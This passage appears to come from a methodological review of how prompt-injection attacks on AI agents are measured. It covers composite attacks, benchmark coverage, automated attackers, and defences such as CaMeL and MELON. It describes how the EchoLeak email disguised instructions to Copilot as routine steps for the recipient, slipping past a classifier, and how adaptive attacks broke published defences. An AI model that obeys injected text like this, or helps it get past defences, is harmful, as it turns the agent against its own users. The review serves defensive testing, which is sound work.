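Some classes almost never occur alone. Only 4 of the 252 templates with obfuscation, and 3 of the 391 with output coercion, contain no other class. A success rate for a benchmark's obfuscated templates therefore measures obfuscation combined with other classes, and testers cannot tell from it how much the obfuscation contributed.

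### EchoLeak and other disclosed attacks

The attacks researchers have demonstrated on real products were no more complicated. None of the thirteen disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis analysed used more than three classes. The 2025 attack that ran code through GitHub Copilot needed only a plain instruction in a source-code comment, although one variant also made the text invisible.

EchoLeak, the 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined instruction manipulation with social engineering. The email phrased its instructions to Copilot as routine steps for the human recipient, which got it past the injection classifier. The social engineering was a false compliance reason for not mentioning the email.

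One of the two parts seems to have countered the classifier, and the other seems to have hidden the source of the attack. But the labels show only what the text contained. Damianakis and Psounis did not test whether EchoLeak would have worked without the compliance reason, and they did not run this kind of test for the other incidents either. Finding out whether a combination matters requires testing its parts separately.

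### Measuring the effect of a combination

Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, defines the gain from combining techniques A and B as the combined success rate minus the better of the two single rates:

gain = ASR(A and B together) − max(ASR(A), ASR(B)).

Suppose A succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, B in 8 of 100, and a text that uses both in 24 of 100. The gain is 24 − 10 = 14 percentage points.

Part of that gain may not come from combining the texts, because an attacker who sent A and B separately would also do better than with either alone. If the two succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92) = 0.172, or 17.2 in 100. The combined text's success rate is 6.8 points higher. If it had succeeded in only 15 of 100 attempts, it would still have gained 5 points over the better single text, but sending both texts separately would have worked more often.

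Two techniques are seldom fully independent, since both are likely to succeed where the agent is weakest. If A succeeded in every scenario where B did, sending both would succeed in only 10 of 100. A tester can avoid assuming independence by running A and B in the same scenarios and counting those where at least one succeeded. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) made a similar comparison with four injection templates. Choosing the most effective template for each task improved on the best single template by only 2.5%.

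With 100 attempts for each version, the 14-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real. The 6.8-point excess over what independence would predict has a margin of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance.

Combined attacks can in principle succeed far more often than they would if their parts worked independently, particularly when an attack has to pass two different obstacles. Suppose a filter lets attack A through 80% of the time, but the model obeys it in only 5% of those cases. The filter lets attack B through 10% of the time, and the model obeys it in 50% of those cases. Alone, A succeeds in 4% of attempts and B in 5%. A text that passed the filter as often as A and persuaded the model as often as B would succeed in 40%. But adding B's wording might also make the filter catch A, and the combination could then do worse than either part. Testers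 therefore cannot calculate a combination's success rate from the success rates of its parts.

### AttackEval's 97.6%

AttackEval, which appeared in April 2026, has the most striking published figure on composite attacks. Wang gives a success rate of 97.6% for a combination of obfuscation and emotional manipulation, a gain of 21.6 points over obfuscation alone. That rate comes from a formula, and no experiment produced it:

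ASR(A and B together) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) + ε.

The terms before ε are the independence rule in another form. ε is a bonus of 0.04 to 0.14 that Wang assumed, with higher values for techniques that work in different ways. Obfuscation had a measured rate of 0.76 and emotional manipulation 0.44, so the independence rule gives a combined rate of 0.76 + 0.44 − 0.334 = 0.866, and the assumed bonus adds the remaining 0.11.

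This formula can never give a combined rate below the better single rate. Wang applied it to all 45 pairs of ten attack categories, so every pair was bound to show a gain. Wang also concludes that the best pairs are those whose techniques complement each other, but the bonus had already raised the rates of those pairs for being complementary.

Independence is also a doubtful rule for this kind of test because it describes an attacker who sends two texts and needs only one to get through. A combined attack uses a single text, and Wang's strictest filter looks for several kinds of suspicious pattern. If each technique risked setting off the filter independently, the combined text would pass only when neither did, which is 0.76 × 0.44, or about 33% of the time. If the obfuscation also hid the emotional appeal from the filter, the rate could be around 76%. Finding the actual rate would require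 testing the combined texts.

Wang counts a prompt as successful if it passes the filter, whether or not a model would then obey it, so even the single rates do not measure successful injections. With no filter, every category scores 100%. The target was a rule-based simulation of an email assistant, which Wang acknowledges may not behave like a real model. Each category had 25 prompts, so the rate of 0.44 represents 11 prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

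AttackEval also reports success rates for models of different strengths, but these don't appear to be independent evidence. The rates for the strongest models are 0.76 for obfuscation, 0.24 for direct commands and 0.12 for assigned personas, the same as the rates for the strictest filter.

### Forty rewritten test cases

Chang and colleagues ran their combined attacks on the 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office work setting, with one randomly chosen attacker goal for each. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote each case so that the attack would depend on a condition, concern the same topic as the user's task, and change only the content of the agent's actions or answer. An automated check accepted 35 of the rewritten cases on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

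None of the 40 original attacks succeeded against the target model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with or without a defence. The variants did better:

| Defence | How it works | Successes out of 40 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 | 17.5% |
| CaMeL | Plans separately from untrusted data and restricts tool calls | 1 | 2.5% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's real task | 8 | 20% |
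| DeBERTa detector | Classifies text with a small model | 3 | 7.5% |
| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to find and remove injections | 3 | 7.5% |

The defences differed more in how much they interfered with the user's work. With the variants present, the agent completed 90% of user tasks under PromptArmor, 40% under the DeBERTa detector and 27.5% under CaMeL.

Forty cases are enough to show that the variants were harder to resist than the originals. If rewriting made no difference, a split of seven successes to none would have a probability of less than 2%. The size of the effect is much less certain. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences, calculates that no successes in 40 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 8.8%. By the same method, seven successes are consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 32%. The sample is also too small to rank most of the defences.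 MELON's result differs by one case from the result with no defence, and the gap between three successes and seven could be chance.

The choice of starting cases and target model made a low baseline likely. AgentDojo's standard template almost never works in the office work setting on some other recent models, and Chang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had resisted all 40 original attacks. A model chosen for a perfect score will tend to do worse on almost any new set of cases. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because a version of Meta SecAlign also went from 0% to 17.5%.

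A more serious limitation is that the experiment changed three properties together. Because each property is yes/no, every case has eight possible versions, and the experiment compared one of these with whatever mixture the original had. A single property might account for the whole effect. For instance, changing a detail in an answer may be an easier goal than making the agent take a new action. The rewriting model could also edit the user's task, so some pairs may differ in more than the attack.

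To separate the effects of the three properties, Chang and colleagues would have needed to run all eight versions of each of the 40 cases, or 320 runs per defence. They present the experiment as a way to find cases that benchmarks miss, such as untested pairs of properties. It supports that use, but it doesn't show that combining the three properties was more effective than using one. The properties also describe the whole attack, including its goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining techniques in the wording.

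### Controlled comparisons

Very few experiments compare a combined text with each of its parts under the same conditions. Four from 2025 and 2026 come close, and they mostly showed small gains from combining the parts.

The largest gains are in the chat-format study by Chang, Jun and Lee, which tested role markers and a fabricated conversation separately and together. By Wang's measure, combining them added 6.4 points on InjecAgent and 6.9 on AgentDojo, though the combined success rate on AgentDojo was 39%, below the 46% expected if the two worked independently. On InjecAgent, the fabricated conversation did worse than a plain injection when used alone but raised the success rate when added to the role markers. A red team that dropped every technique that did poorly alone would have missed this. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the conversations also changed the wording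 of the request.

*Beyond Instruction Override* keeps more of the attack fixed. It has 90 cases in which someone tries to corrupt a task that an agent is already doing, such as a buyer who wants a larger refund than the order record allows. Within each case, the user's task, the attacker, the location of the injection and the harmful outcome stay the same, and only the attacker's reasoning changes. The buyer might simply demand the larger sum, cite a false refund policy, or claim that the platform has already authorised the amount. A single attack uses one of six such approaches, and a combined attack uses several.

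The table gives average ASRs in per cent across five models.

| Defence | Plain demand | Best single approach | Combined | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 21.2 | 21.8 | +0.6 |
| Spotlighting | 12.7 | 19.0 | 19.8 | +0.8 |
| Repeating the user's request | 6.3 | 15.8 | 14.4 | −1.4 |
| DRIFT, removing injections only | 2.4 | 12.1 | 14.0 | +1.9 |
| DRIFT, also checking actions | 2.5 | 11.4 | 13.3 | +1.9 |
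| Progent, restricting tool calls | 12.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | −0.2 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| ARGUS, checking evidence for actions | 8.1 | 12.3 | 11.3 | −1.0 |

Combining approaches made almost no difference. Without a defence, the combined attacks had a success rate of 21.8%, whereas the two most successful approaches would together reach about 36% if they worked independently. One likely reason is that the benchmark kept a single attack only if it was enough on its own to justify the harmful outcome, so adding further arguments made little difference. There was one combined attack for each of the 90 cases, so differences of a percentage point or two could also be due to chance.

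The measured benefit of combining attacks depends on which single attack is used for comparison. When DRIFT only removed injections, plain demands succeeded 2.4% of the time, false claims about the current situation 12.1%, and combined attacks 14.0%. A tester who ran only plain demands and combined attacks would conclude that combining them was highly effective, even though false claims alone did almost as well.

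*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on long documents, such as research papers and email threads. One of its attacks combines four older techniques, including an override phrase and a false statement that the original task is complete. Across 32 combinations of model and task, the combined attack's success rate ranged from 2 percentage points below to 4 above that of the best single technique, with an average gain of 0.2 points. Each rate comes from 100 documents and has a margin of error of up to 9.6 points, so none of these differences means much. In a few cases, the best single technique already succeeded every time, leaving no room for improvement.

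Switching to a different technique had a much larger effect. When GPT-4.1 screened CVs, the combined attack succeeded 29% of the time, while a message falsely claiming to come from someone in authority succeeded 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues treat this message as a single technique, but their example also includes an argument for the rating the attacker wants. Under PIAtlas it would probably count as two techniques, so whether an attack is composite depends partly on the taxonomy.

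The most carefully controlled experiment found that combining two additions did not help the attack, though its target was unusual. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions and writes no text. In 510 cases from InjecAgent, they added an importance marker, an override phrase, both or neither to the same request. Over 2,550 calls for each version, Jev chose the attacker's action 2.0% of the time with neither addition, 2.2% with the importance marker alone, and never with the override phrase, alone or in combination.

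By Wang's measure, the gain was therefore −2.2 points. Wu and Lim could trace this loss to the override phrase because they also tested the plain request. The phrase lowered the average probability that Jev gave to the attacker's action by 3.2 percentage points, while the importance marker had little effect. The result shows that adding a well-known technique can weaken an attack, but it may not carry over to the agents in the other studies, because all the successes involved the same attacker goal and Jev works differently from those agents.

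Automated attackers provide some indirect evidence that combining techniques helps. In the AUTOPI study, Damianakis and Psounis examined the successful injections of an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning to succeed as often as possible. More than 99% contained a claim of authority, and 95% contained an argument that the agent was obliged to act. The training evidently favoured texts with several techniques, but nobody removed one technique to test whether the others would have worked without it.

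AUTOPI's search tries one sub-technique per injection, and combinations remain future work. With 529 attempts per scenario on AgentDojo, the search broke 42.9% of scenarios, while rewriting the benchmark's standard template, which combines three classes, broke 67.0%. On the 41 competition scenarios, however, the search broke 14 and the rewritten template broke 12. The template was written for AgentDojo, so its success there may come more from its fit to those scenarios than from the number of techniques it contains.

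## Measuring how much of the attack space a test covers

No test can include every technique in every combination, so a tester needs some measure of what is missing. Omissions matter because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

### The weakest class

Damianakis and Psounis's inequality shows that leaving a class of technique out of a test can make a system look safer than it is, but never less safe.

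Suppose a system resists instruction manipulation in 95% of scenarios, social engineering in 90% and obfuscation in 50%. A team that tests only the first two classes will report a worst result of 90%. Running another 10,000 tests of those classes would make that figure more precise but would not reveal the weakness to obfuscation. Real gaps can be larger. In *The Framing Gap*, a 2026 study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, reframing one request to leak data raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%.

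Even the lowest survival rate of any class overstates the system's security, because a real attacker can use a different class in each scenario. In the example, the three classes break 5%, 10% and 50% of scenarios. If no scenario is vulnerable to more than one class, an attacker who can use all three breaks 65%, and the system survives in 35%.

### Pairs of attack properties

A set of tests can also include two properties separately but never together. It might contain hidden injections and conditional injections, but none that are both hidden and conditional. Chang and colleagues looked for such gaps using their nine two-valued dimensions.

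Testing all 512 configurations would be a lot of work, so Chang and colleagues counted pairs of values instead. There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine dimensions, and each choice allows four combinations of values, such as hidden and conditional, for a total of 144 pairs. Pairwise coverage is the share of these pairs that occur in at least one test case.

The nine benchmarks they labelled, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and Trojan Hippo Bench, together miss 19 of the 144 pairs (13.2%). Most of the missing pairs combine two of the less common values, such as "hidden", "conditional" and "changes the agent's memory". The benchmarks miss 15 of the 36 pairs of this kind (41.7%), compared with four of the other 108.

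A single benchmark usually covers much less than the nine benchmarks do together. Most of the nine concentrate on injections that are visible, readable, unconditional, contained in one input and not meant to change the agent's memory. A benchmark limited to those values in those five dimensions would cover at most 74 of the 144 pairs, about 51%, even if it included every combination of values in the other four dimensions.

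The count of 19 is approximate. Chang and colleagues labelled LLMail-Inject by its four attack scenarios, not by its 208,095 distinct emails, so they may have missed pairs that participants created in their wording. They also treated encoded text as a special case, because testers can easily make encoded versions of existing attacks. If they counted pairs as covered on that basis, the benchmarks' real gaps are larger. Other gaps, such as injections that change memory, are harder to fill, because testing them requires an agent with memory and a test that continues into a later session.

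### What pairwise coverage guarantees

Pairwise coverage comes from software testing, where it helps to find faults that appear only when two conditions hold at once. Testers don't need a separate test for each pair, because every test covers many pairs. In an example from NIST, five tests cover all the pairs for four yes/no factors, which have 16 full configurations:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
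| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In any two columns, the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 all appear. Such a table is called a covering array.

Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum number of tests for k two-valued factors. It is the smallest N for which

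k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Five tests are enough for C(4, 3) = 4 factors, and six are enough for C(5, 3) = 10. Nine factors therefore need six tests.

Six well-chosen injections could cover all 144 pairs, while nine benchmarks with more than 200,000 attacks between them miss 19. A benchmark's size is therefore a poor guide to its coverage. Pairwise coverage is also a weak standard, because a team could reach 100% with six attempts and leave 506 of the 512 configurations untested.

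Larger combinations need more tests. The minimums in this table are from Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*.

| Combinations of nine two-valued factors | How many there are | Fewest tests that cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 144 | 6 |
| Groups of three | 672 | 12 |
| Groups of four | 2,016 | 24 |
| All nine together | 512 | 512 |

Each test covers 84 three-way combinations, so any six tests cover at most 504 of the 672 and miss at least a quarter.

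For ordinary software, that may be acceptable. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that about 40% of a web server's failures came from a single value, such as a file name that was too long. Another 30% came from two values together, and almost 90% involved three or fewer. Pairwise tests miss most failures that need three or more values. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a pump error that needed four conditions at once, including a charged battery and exactly 31 elapsed days. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, which it calls "effectively exhaustive" because nearly all known failures involve six factors or fewer.

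This reasoning is much weaker for prompt injection. A conventional software fault usually appears whenever its conditions hold, so one test can find it, but injections that share the same properties may succeed or fail depending on their wording and on chance. If injections with a certain pair of properties succeed 5% of the time, a single test will miss the weakness 95% of the time, yet the pair will still count as covered. An attacker can also search for the rare combination that works, whereas ordinary users meet it only by accident.

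Pairwise coverage is better at revealing gaps. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* recommends measuring the share of combinations that a test set leaves out, because nobody has shown that the software handles them correctly.

### Technique coverage

Technique coverage is the share of a taxonomy's techniques for which an attacker found at least one successful injection. Damianakis and Psounis measured it in their AUTOPI study, using the 34 techniques in PIAtlas. They compared two AUTOPI runs with three other automated attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. In one run, AUTOPI tried to cover as many techniques as possible, and in the other it only rewrote AgentDojo's standard template.

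| Attacker | ASR per scenario, % | Techniques that succeeded, of 34 | Sub-techniques that succeeded, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's template, unchanged | 10.4 | 5 | 5 |
| AUTOPI, seeking coverage | 42.9 | 31 | 78 |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the template | 68.2 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner, which uses a library of strategies | 57.3 | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill, trained with reinforcement learning | 84.1 | 21 | 38 |

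The third outside attacker, AutoDojo, did not run on the office work scenarios. It covered 21 techniques on the rest.

Climbing the Hill broke almost twice as many scenarios as the coverage-seeking run but covered ten fewer techniques. The ASRs in the table come from runs where each attacker had about the same computing budget or less, while the coverage figures come from longer runs. Even in its longer run, where it broke 87.4% of scenarios, Climbing the Hill covered only 21 techniques.

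A developer who saw only the 84.1% would know that the system was weak, but not in how many ways. In scenario framing, for example, the class missing from several common agent benchmarks, Climbing the Hill and PIMiner each had one success and AutoDojo had none. The coverage-seeking run had 16, spread over all four of the class's techniques.

No attacker succeeded with all 34 techniques against this model. The coverage-seeking run had no successes with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeals, but at least one of the other attackers succeeded with each of these, so every technique worked for at least one attacker.

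The two AUTOPI runs also differed in how quickly they stopped finding new techniques. The template-rewriting run found all 20 of its techniques within 100 attempts per scenario. The coverage-seeking run had found 24 by then and reached 31 after 529. A longer run therefore doesn't guarantee wider coverage if the attacker keeps varying the same text.

### Present, tried and successful

Pairwise coverage and technique coverage are easy to confuse because both are percentages of a taxonomy. A tester should keep three quantities apart:

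| Quantity | What it describes | Effect of a more secure system |
|---|---|---|
| Properties present in the tests | The test cases | None |
| Techniques tried | The attacker's effort | None, or a rise if the attacker has to keep going |
| Techniques that succeeded | The attacker and the system together | A fall |

Technique coverage counts only the techniques that succeed, so it falls as a system becomes more secure and would be zero for every attacker against a perfectly secure system. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the coverage-seeking run broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered 9 techniques, while the same kind of search covered 31 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B.

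Low technique coverage is therefore ambiguous. Coverage of 2 out of 34 could mean that a red team tried all 34 techniques and only two succeeded, in which case the system may be strong. It could also mean that the team tried only two techniques and both succeeded, in which case the system may be vulnerable to many of the others. Readers can use technique coverage to compare attackers on one system, or systems under one attacker. When both change, readers also need to know how many techniques were tried.

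A plan that lists all 34 techniques does not prove that the team tried them, because an injection does not always use the technique its author intended. Damianakis and Psounis checked 132 successful injections from the coverage-seeking run, and only 78% showed the intended technique. On the 41 competition scenarios, the model that wrote the injections also produced nothing usable in 24% of the planned attempts at new techniques, partly because it declined some of the attackers' goals.

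One failed attempt is also poor evidence that a technique doesn't work. In a competition run by the computing company Lambda with the University of California, Berkeley, 22 teams built agents to attack and defend 21 scenarios. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that about 9% of the 1,433 winning attacks were nearly identical to one that failed, sometimes because of a single word. A team that tried only the failed version would have recorded the technique as unsuccessful.

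AUTOPI's own count has a similar limitation because testing stopped at the first success in each scenario, so techniques late in its order had fewer chances. The 54 sub-techniques with no success may include some that would have worked.

### Counting what an attack does and where it enters

ASPIRE, a Google red-teaming system, includes an injection's goal and its route into the system, which PIAtlas deliberately leaves out. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) defines a unique vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, a method and an environment with at least one successful test. For example, a calendar entry that gets the agent to send an email without permission is a different vulnerability from a document that does the same.

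He and colleagues tested two search strategies separately and together on AgentDojo's simulated environments, with an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Search strategy | ASR per attempt, % | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up promising leads | 45.5 | 24 |
| Look for new kinds of failure | 40.0 | 81 |
| Both | 52.4 | 96 |

A tester who chose the strategy with the higher ASR would have found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The combined search did best on both measures, but it may also have run more tests, because He and colleagues allowed each strategy up to eight per round.

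ASPIRE's ASRs are not comparable with AUTOPI's. ASPIRE generates both the user's request and the injection and chooses the target consequence, while AUTOPI is limited to the user tasks and goals that a benchmark provides. ASPIRE also measures ASR per attempt, whereas AUTOPI measures it per scenario.

The number of unique vulnerabilities has no fixed maximum, because ASPIRE adapts its methods and consequences to each agent. A count of 96 on one agent and 50 on another therefore does not mean that the first is twice as vulnerable. Surface coverage is a percentage, so it does have a maximum. ASPIRE's tests reached 98.4% of the available tools and all the environments.

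Counting vulnerabilities can also change how defences rank. In the next table, the ASRs come from He and colleagues, and the reductions in unique vulnerabilities come from Damianakis and Psounis.

| Defence | ASR per attempt, % | Unique vulnerabilities removed, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | |
| Spotlighting | 45.9 | 7.3 |
| MELON | 51.0 | 18.8 |
| PIGuard | 42.0 | 12.5 |

PIGuard reduced the attack success rate the most and MELON barely changed it, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities. One likely explanation is that MELON blocked some kinds of attack completely and the search then used its attempts on the kinds that still worked. None of the three defences reduced the number of working methods.

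### How evenly the successes are spread

Coverage gives a technique the same credit for one success as for a thousand. Diversity measures add information about how the successes are distributed. He and colleagues use two of them. If p₁ to p_K are the shares of successes in K categories, normalised entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) ÷ ln K,

which runs from 0, when all successes fall in one category, to 1, when they are spread evenly. The Gini–Simpson index is

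1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²),

the probability that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories.

Suppose an attacker has 100 successes, 97 with one technique and one with each of three others. Coverage of the four techniques is 100%, but the normalised entropy is only 0.12 and the Gini–Simpson index 0.06. With 25 successes for each technique, coverage would be the same, but entropy would rise to 1 and the Gini–Simpson index to 0.75. Entropy is more sensitive to rare categories than the Gini–Simpson index, which depends mostly on the common ones.

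In the ASPIRE study, the entropy of the methods was nearly the same for all four language models that ran the search, from 0.77 to 0.79. The entropy of the consequences was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash but 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The smaller model varied its methods about as much but repeated the same kinds of harm more often.

Damianakis and Psounis instead compare successful injections in pairs. The Jaccard distance between two injections is the share of their combined techniques that only one of them uses, so it is 0 if they use the same techniques and 1 if they have none in common. The average distance was 0.75 for the coverage-seeking run, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. The gap is partly because AUTOPI's injections have fewer labels each, and short lists overlap less.

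### Is AUTOPI's lead real?

Damianakis and Psounis built AUTOPI around their own taxonomy and then scored every attacker with the same taxonomy. An attacker that works through a list will naturally do well when the score is the number of items on that list that succeeded. They checked for this circularity in several ways.

Each successful attack was labeled by technique from its text alone, with the attacker and the intended technique hidden. The attackers were also compared on equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AUTOPI's coverage-seeking run averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

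That comparison is somewhat unfair to AUTOPI, which starts every scenario with AgentDojo's unchanged template. The template accounts for nearly a quarter of the coverage-seeking run's successes. On the scenarios the template could not break, the run averaged 26.0 techniques and PIMiner averaged 20.8.

The most independent check is the Vendi score, which does not use the taxonomy and estimates how many distinct injections a set effectively contains. Damianakis and Psounis calculated it after removing the attacker's goal from each injection and converting the remaining text into a vector. For 98 successful injections, the score was 9.7 for both the coverage-seeking run and PIMiner, 5.9 for Climbing the Hill and 3.4 for AutoDojo. With a different text encoder, PIMiner scored highest. AUTOPI scored highest with both encoders only after Damianakis and Psounis excluded the scenarios that the template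 could break.

AUTOPI's lead over AutoDojo therefore seems real. Its lead over Climbing the Hill is clear when coverage is measured by technique, but depends on the encoder when coverage is measured by wording. Its lead over PIMiner is smaller than it appears from the headline figures and also depends on the measure.

### Labelling errors and small samples

Labelling errors can change coverage a lot, because one wrong label on a success can add a whole technique. The study used three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 to label each text and counted a technique if at least two agreed. A single call had an F1 score of 0.89 for techniques and 0.95 for classes against a reference set of 64 texts. An author made that set by settling the labels on which trial calls had disagreed, so it may not reveal errors that all the calls shared.

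Some labels were also missing because the model provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls. Damianakis and Psounis excluded texts with fewer than two labellers. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B, this exclusion removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's. The excluded texts could have contained techniques that would have narrowed AUTOPI's lead.

Small samples are a bigger problem on secure systems. The coverage-seeking run broke six Haiku 5.5 scenarios and covered nine techniques. AgentDojo's template, a single text that uses five techniques, broke four of those scenarios, and two other injections added the remaining four techniques. Climbing the Hill covered seven techniques with five broken scenarios, so one more success for either attacker could have changed their order.

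A small sample can reverse which attacker appears to cover more techniques. On the competition scenarios, with eight successes each, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques and AUTOPI's coverage-seeking run averaged 8.8. PIMiner's injections contained about five techniques each, while AUTOPI's contained fewer than two. When Damianakis and Psounis reduced the AgentDojo results to eight successes per attacker, PIMiner also led there. AUTOPI led only when each attacker had at least 60 successes. Coverage measured from a few successes therefore mainly reflects how many techniques an attacker puts into each injection.

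### One taxonomy and no deliberate combinations

None of these checks shows that PIAtlas is the right taxonomy, and Damianakis and Psounis have not run AUTOPI with another one. A different taxonomy would produce different injections and percentages. Even a very high score would be little evidence about properties outside the taxonomy, such as whether an injection is hidden from the user or takes effect only in a later session.

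Grouping attacks by their text instead of by a taxonomy only partly solves the problem. Lambda sorted its competition's winning attacks into ten clusters. Four clusters, with 46% of the attacks, contained styles that won in several scenarios, and together they covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. Each of the other six was concentrated in one scenario, so those clusters may reflect the subject of an attack as much as its technique. Still, counting scenarios is not enough, because attacks from three different clusters succeeded in one email-sorting scenario. Running a thousand more tests from one of those clusters would have left the other two untested.

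AUTOPI's search aimed for one sub-technique per injection, so it could cover every technique and still miss a weakness that appears only when two occur together. Its successful injections averaged 2.1 labels, but those combinations were not deliberate. Testing each pair of sub-techniques separately would take 8,646 attempts per scenario.

Covering arrays would not help much here. In principle, eight texts could cover all four combinations of present and absent for every pair of 34 techniques. But in the standard construction, seven of the eight texts would contain about 19 techniques each. If an attack succeeded, testers could not tell which pair had mattered, and a failure might only mean that the text made no sense.

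### Narrow attacks as training data

Developers often train the next version of a model on the injections that red teams find, so the model may not learn to resist the kinds of attack that red teams miss. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a 2026 study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, tested this by adding automatically generated attacks, which had clustered around two templates, to a model's training data. After the extra training, the ASR on a family of attacks that the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

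Training on the extra attacks left the model slightly more vulnerable to unfamiliar injections. The model may have learned to recognise the two templates and relied less on whether an instruction matched the user's task. But the difference was only five percentage points in one experiment, so it does not show that narrow training usually does harm.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, one jailbreak study found that models resisted unseen attacks better when their training examples covered more attack skills, even with the same number of examples. Keeping the number the same separates the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, which a developer cannot do by simply adding more attacks.

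Automated attackers tend to produce narrow training sets unless developers prevent it. OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red converged on a narrow class of strategies when it was trained against a single defender. Google rewards Gemini 4's red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques, because new wordings of an old technique add little. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AUTOPI's injections, so whether AUTOPI's wider coverage would produce a safer model remains untested. A fair test would train one copy of a model on a narrow set of attacks and another copy on a varied set of the same size, then attack both with techniques that neither set contained.

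## Attackers that adapt, and attempt budgets

A test can include every known technique and still be too easy if the attacker tries each one only once. The result depends on who the attacker is, what they learn from each failure, and how many attempts they get.

### How fixed tests age

An injection that many testers reuse gradually stops working. Developers train models on it and add it to their filters, so its success rate falls even if the systems are no better at resisting other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis write that a static benchmark increasingly measures how stale its templates have become.

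OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's latest model that July, scored above 97% on several internal benchmarks of indirect injection in developer tools and browsers, which leaves little room to detect further improvement. Attacks with forged reasoning succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But a developer who reran only the old attacks could not tell whether the model had learned to resist forged reasoning in general or only those examples of it.

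Testing an agent only against existing attacks can understate how vulnerable it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical blog post by the US AI Safety Institute, reports tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for the same agent, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

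### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A defence tested only against existing attacks can look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four general methods (gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human exploration) and adapted each attack to the defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

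Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result for agents, in which attackers with full access to the model's internals raised the attack success rate above 50% against each of the eight defences tested.

These results are strong evidence against the original near-zero figures, but they don't show that the defences are useless. Suppose an attacker needs one attempt to break an undefended system and 5,000 to break a defended one. With a large enough budget, the success rate is 100% in both cases, but the defence has made the attack far more work and much easier to notice. A tester needs to report both the first-attempt rate and the final rate to show this benefit as well as the defence's weakness.

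### Who attacks, and what they can see

Adaptive attackers are usually people, search programs or trained models. People think of attacks that aren't in any test set, but they are slow and expensive. A search program typically uses a language model to rewrite failed injections and can make hundreds of attempts overnight. A trained attacker is a model that has already been trained against other targets, so even its first attempts in a new scenario draw on what tends to work.

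An attacker's success depends as much on feedback as on skill. AUTOPI receives more feedback than the participants in LLMail-Inject, who never saw the assistant's replies. After each attempt, it receives the outcome, the agent's tool calls, the tools' outputs and the visible replies, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. A judge model then classifies any failure, for example as an injection that the agent noticed but treated as data.

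In Google DeepMind's 2025 account of testing Gemini, Shi and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's final output. A grey-box attacker also has information such as the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs, and can use it to tell whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding. Shi and colleagues consider grey-box access realistic because attackers can often estimate this information indirectly.

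Their attacker also has a harder job than AUTOPI in one respect, because it must write a single injection that works for many users. If u is the user's request, p the private information, x the injection and M the model, the attacker looks for

x* = arg max over x of E[A(M(u, p, x), p)],

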